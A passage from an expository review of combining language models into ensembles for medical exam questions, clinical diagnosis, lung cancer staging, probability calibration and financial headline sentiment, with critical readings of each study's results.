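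### Medical exam questions

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Synergy for Ensemble Learning in Medical Question Answering*, combined four 13-billion-parameter models. Llama 2 and Vicuna are general models, while MedAlpaca and MedLlama had extra training on medical text. They tested on three datasets. MedMCQA has four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams, MedQA-USMLE has five-option questions in the style of the American licensing exam, and PubMedQA has yes, no or maybe questions drawn from research abstracts.

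The first method is a weighted vote adapted from boosting. Unlike EnsemW2S, which uses boosting to train new members, it changes only the models' weights. All four models start with equal weights. The method measures each model's error rate on labelled questions, adjusts its weight by half the AdaBoost weight, and repeats this until the vote's accuracy stops changing. The AdaBoost weight is negative for any model that is wrong more than half the time. EnsemW2S corrects for this, but this method does not, and on the two exam datasets all four models are wrong more than half the time. A model with 32% accuracy on four-option questions gets an adjustment of −0.38, even though guessing would score only 25%.

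The second method learns different weights for different kinds of question. It converts each question into an embedding with Clinical-BERT, a small model trained on clinical notes, and sorts the embeddings into clusters. It then repeats the first method inside each cluster. Yang and colleagues used 9 clusters for MedMCQA, 12 for PubMedQA and 5 for MedQA-USMLE. MedLlama had 13% of the total weight in one MedMCQA cluster of short factual questions and 44% in another with detailed patient descriptions, perhaps because the model's training data included clinical notes.

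| Model or method | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | MedQA-USMLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 32.03% | 93.09% | 24.61% |
| MedLlama | 31.03% | 86.11% | 23.58% |
| MedAlpaca | 27.97% | 95.27% | 37.26% |
| Vicuna | 26.13% | 93.15% | 24.14% |
| One set of weights | 35.84% | 96.21% | 37.26% |
| Weights by cluster | 38.01% | 96.36% | 38.13% |
| Gain of cluster weights over the best model | +5.98 points | +1.09 points | +0.87 points |

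The gain on MedMCQA is about 250 of 4,183 test questions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain on MedQA-USMLE is 11 of 1,272, which is less than the standard error of the score. The PubMedQA result is hard to interpret. Experts reviewed only 1,000 of the dataset's questions, but the test set has 11,269, so most of its answers must come from an automatic procedure. MedAlpaca also scored 95.3% on this test set but only 69.5% on a sample of 200 PubMedQA questions earlier in the same study.

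The larger problem is the choice of members. In that earlier stage, GPT-4 scored 71% on 200 MedMCQA questions, while the best ensemble scored 38% on the full test. The question sets differ, but the three small models tested on both scored only two to six points higher on the 200 questions, so most of the 33-point gap is probably real. A user with access to GPT-4 would have gained far more by switching to it than by combining the four small models. The ensemble was also slower, taking 6 to 12 seconds per question instead of one or two.

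### Diagnosing written cases

A doctor has to think of the diagnosis without the short list of options that exam questions offer. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) gave 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform for doctors, to Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B, Mistral Large and GPT-4. Each case's author supplied the correct diagnosis, and a board of licensed professionals checked it before any user saw the case.

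Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses in order. The researchers matched every diagnosis to a code in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for the same disease counted as one. A diagnosis ranked r-th by a model earned 1/r points, multiplied by a weight for that model's accuracy. Suppose three models, each with a weight of 1, rank different diseases first (pneumonia, heart failure and asthma) but all rank pulmonary embolism second. Pulmonary embolism earns 3 × ½ = 1.5 points and the others earn one each, so it tops the combined list although no model ranked it first.

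The combination of all five models was more likely than any single model to include the correct diagnosis among its top five, and this held in each of the five most common specialties. Its first diagnosis was correct about as often as the best model's. This makes sense because a list of five can include a correct diagnosis that only one or two models propose, while the diagnosis ranked first is usually the one most models favour. An ensemble may therefore be more useful for giving a doctor possibilities to consider than for choosing among them.

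The models also tended to miss the same cases. They agreed with one another more often than with physicians, and the difference was especially large when both were wrong. Individual models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases. In those cases, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five physicians 55% to 65% of the time. Adding one physician improved every model, although four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. A less accurate member can thus help if its errors are different enough, as Turkmen and colleagues' information measure predicts.

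Zöller and colleagues learned the weights on a fifth of the cases, about 427, and tested them on the rest, so the gains did not come from fitting the weights to the test answers. But all the cases came from one platform, whose editors may favour instructive cases over very common and very rare ones. The researchers regard the improvements as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and physicians might improve the results of stronger models less.

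### Staging lung cancer

*Large language model ensemble for automated TNM staging from radiology reports* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller evaluation of more recent models on a task with a fixed set of answers, determining the stage of lung cancer from reports on chest scans. The TNM system describes the tumour (T), its spread to lymph nodes (N) and its spread to other parts of the body (M). Two radiologists set the correct labels independently and resolved disagreements by discussion.

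Two systems came first and second in an international competition. One asked GPT-4o three times, each time with seven different example reports, and took a majority vote on T, N and M separately. The other alternated between GPT-4o and Gemini-2 and used software to optimise the prompts.

| System | T correct | N correct | M correct | All three correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o repeated | 70.4% | 91.4% | 88.9% | 65.4% |
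| GPT-4o and Gemini-2 | 72.8% | 93.8% | 84.0% | 63.0% |

On the validation reports, three runs of GPT-4o did better than one, but five did no better than three. The comparison between repeating one model and mixing two is inconclusive. The difference in the last column comes from only two of the 81 test reports. Those 81 reports cover just nine patients, each described by nine radiologists, so a single unusual patient could reverse the order. The systems also used different prompts, so the difference can't be attributed to the choice of models.

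Voting cannot correct some of the errors. The label M1a, for a certain kind of spread within the chest, never appeared in the training reports from which the first system drew its examples. In another case, a report mentioned "possible invasion into the left pulmonary artery". Two experienced clinicians read this as T4, the most advanced tumour category, but the official label was T2b, based only on the tumour's size, because the report was uncertain about the invasion. If every model reads such phrases as the clinicians did, all their answers are scored as wrong.

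### How confident an ensemble should be

In medicine, a probability is often more useful than a yes or no. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, of the patients to whom a calibrated predictor gives a 70% risk of a disease, 70% have it. Expected calibration error measures how far a predictor is from being calibrated. It sorts predictions into bands by their stated probability, finds the gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency in each band, and averages the gaps.

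Good calibration alone does not make a predictor useful. If 20 of 100 patients stay in hospital for a week, a model that gives every patient a probability of 20% has a calibration error of zero but does not distinguish those who stay from those who don't. Researchers therefore also report the AUC, which would be 50% here, and the Brier score, for which lower is better. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is one if the event happens and zero if it doesn't.

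Kruse, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, try to improve calibration by choosing a different subset of models for every patient. Their method, MUSE, asks each model the same yes-or-no question ten times and treats the share of yes answers as its probability. It starts with the prediction furthest from 50%, then adds others in order of confidence. For each enlarged subset, it measures how far the predictions lie from their average, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two probabilities p and q this is

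$$JS(p,q) = h\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{h(p)+h(q)}{2},$$

where h is the uncertainty in bits, as in Turkmen and colleagues' method. Once the subset has reached a minimum size, MUSE stops as soon as a new prediction raises the average divergence by more than a set tolerance.

Suppose three models give a patient probabilities of 90%, 85% and 30%. The first two have an average divergence of 0.001 bits from their mean, and adding the third raises this to 0.064 bits. If that is too high, MUSE leaves out the third model and returns 87.5%, whereas the plain average of all three would be 68.3%. This works well if the third model is unreliable, but if the first two share a mistake, MUSE discards the only prediction that disagrees with them. Models can share mistakes like this after a distribution shift.

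The clinical tests used two collections of hospital records, MIMIC and EHRShot, and four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For predicting death in hospital from the MIMIC records, choosing subsets of models with MUSE brought no visible benefit over averaging all of them. MUSE had an AUC of 59.6%, a calibration error of 2.4% and a Brier score of 0.105, while the plain average had 59.5%, 2.3% and 0.102.

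For stays of at least seven days, the average's published advantage is much larger, with a Brier score of 0.078 against 0.260 for MUSE, but these results seem to contain an error. By Krogh and Vedelsby's theorem, the squared error of an average equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. The four models' Brier scores average 0.361, and the variance of probabilities cannot exceed 0.25, so the average cannot score below 0.111. Either the average used predictions other than those listed, or one of the numbers is wrong.

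On EHRShot, results depended on the ensemble's members. For predicting heart attacks, three of the four models together had a Brier score of 0.244, slightly better than the best single model's 0.255. For high blood fats, the single models had AUCs between 44% and 53%, close to guessing. MUSE had an AUC of 33%, so it gave a patient with the condition a lower probability than a patient without it about two thirds of the time. For lupus, MUSE had a calibration error of 10.9%, compared with 3.7% for the best-calibrated single model. MUSE has no labels for checking which members are accurate, so it can select a confident group that is wrong.

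### Financial headlines

In one finance study, the ensemble members were about equally good, which is when Chen found that combining models helps. Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis*, classified about 65,000 headlines from Bloomberg's daily market summaries as positive, negative or indecisive. They used two small language models, FinBERT and DistilRoBERTa, along with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and fine-tuned all except GPT-4 on some of the headlines.

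The best single model, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5, had an F-score of 0.51, and the other two fine-tuned models had 0.50 and 0.49. The F-score combines precision, the share of a model's labels that are right, with recall, the share of each class that it finds. Guessing would give 0.33. A vote of the three fine-tuned models left the F-score unchanged. Adding the models without fine-tuning to the vote raised it by 0.01 but lowered recall by 0.01.

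To explain this, Lefort and colleagues use Condorcet's jury theorem from 1785, which shows that voting helps when members are independent and right more than half the time. They extend it to more than two options and list four conditions: the models must be equally good, better than guessing, equally likely to choose each wrong option, and independent. They argue that the first three conditions hold, so the models cannot be independent.

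Their conclusion is probably right, and a rough calculation supports it. The three fine-tuned models each label about 52% of headlines correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the two wrong labels, a vote that breaks ties at random would be right 59% of the time. That seven-point gain would have been easy to see among so many headlines. However, Lefort and colleagues go too far in claiming that a vote cannot beat its best member unless the members are independent. In the earlier example of unanimous answers, members whose errors had a correlation of 0.44 still gained 7.7 points by voting.

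The dependence may come from the labels rather than the models. An algorithm labelled each headline by the market's movement the next day, not by the headline's content. For example, "Euro and Pound Gain on Hawkish Central Bank Policies" is labelled "negative". If every model read the tone of every headline correctly but the market followed that tone only 52% of the time, each model would score 52%, all their errors would coincide, and a vote would also score 52%. A shared reference can raise the correlation in this way, as the human ratings did in the résumé test. The result is therefore poor evidence for the claim by Lefort and colleagues that GPT models lack the ability to reason about finance, though it does show that voting cannot supply information about tomorrow's prices that the headlines do not contain.

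### Why some fields gain more than others

The table lists these gains alongside the strength of the best model and the labelled data used for each ensemble. It includes Turkmen and colleagues' test, which used much stronger models on true-or-false statements made from MedMCQA.

| Test | Best single model | Gain from combining | Labelled examples for choosing or weighting members |
|---|---|---|---|
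| General subjects, MMLU (Cohen and colleagues) | 70.8% | +2.7 points | 1,540 |
| Indian medical exams (Yang and colleagues) | 32.0% | +6.0 points | Up to 182,822 |
| The same exams as true-or-false statements (Turkmen and colleagues) | 82.9% | +0.8 points | About 6,700 |
| Written cases, first diagnosis (Zöller and colleagues) | GPT-4 or a model of its generation | About zero | About 427 |
| Financial headlines (Lefort and colleagues) | F-score 0.51 | 0 to 0.01 | None for the vote |

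The two results on Indian medical exams suggest that ensembles gain less when their members are stronger, although the change of format also plays a part, since a true-or-false statement is easier to guess. But weak members do not guarantee a large gain. On the American exam, the four small models were about as weak as on the Indian one, yet combining them added only 0.9 points. MedAlpaca led the others by 12.7 points there, so they could seldom correct it, whereas on the Indian exams all four were within six points of each other. The financial models were just as evenly matched but made the same errors.

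Models with different training can make up for some of each other's weaknesses, as MedLlama's larger weight on detailed patient cases suggests. General models from different companies seem to do this less well. In the study of Colombian law, models that missed a question usually chose the same wrong option, and in the diagnostic cases a physician could often supply what a model had missed. A specialist model with different training or a human expert may be a better addition to an ensemble of general models than another general model.

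In these medical and financial tests, the researchers learned weights and chose ensemble members using data from the same source as the test questions. The lung cancer reports described new patients, but the same nine radiologists wrote them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles could do worse if the data changed, and their results show how. MedAlpaca was by far the best of the four models on the American exam but third on the Indian one, where Llama 2 was four points more accurate. Weights learned on the American exam would still have favoured MedAlpaca on the Indian questions. Hospitals differ in their patients and in how doctors write and read reports. An ensemble tuned to the cautious labels in the lung cancer data would understage some patients by the standards of the two clinicians who reviewed them, even if its members agreed on every report.
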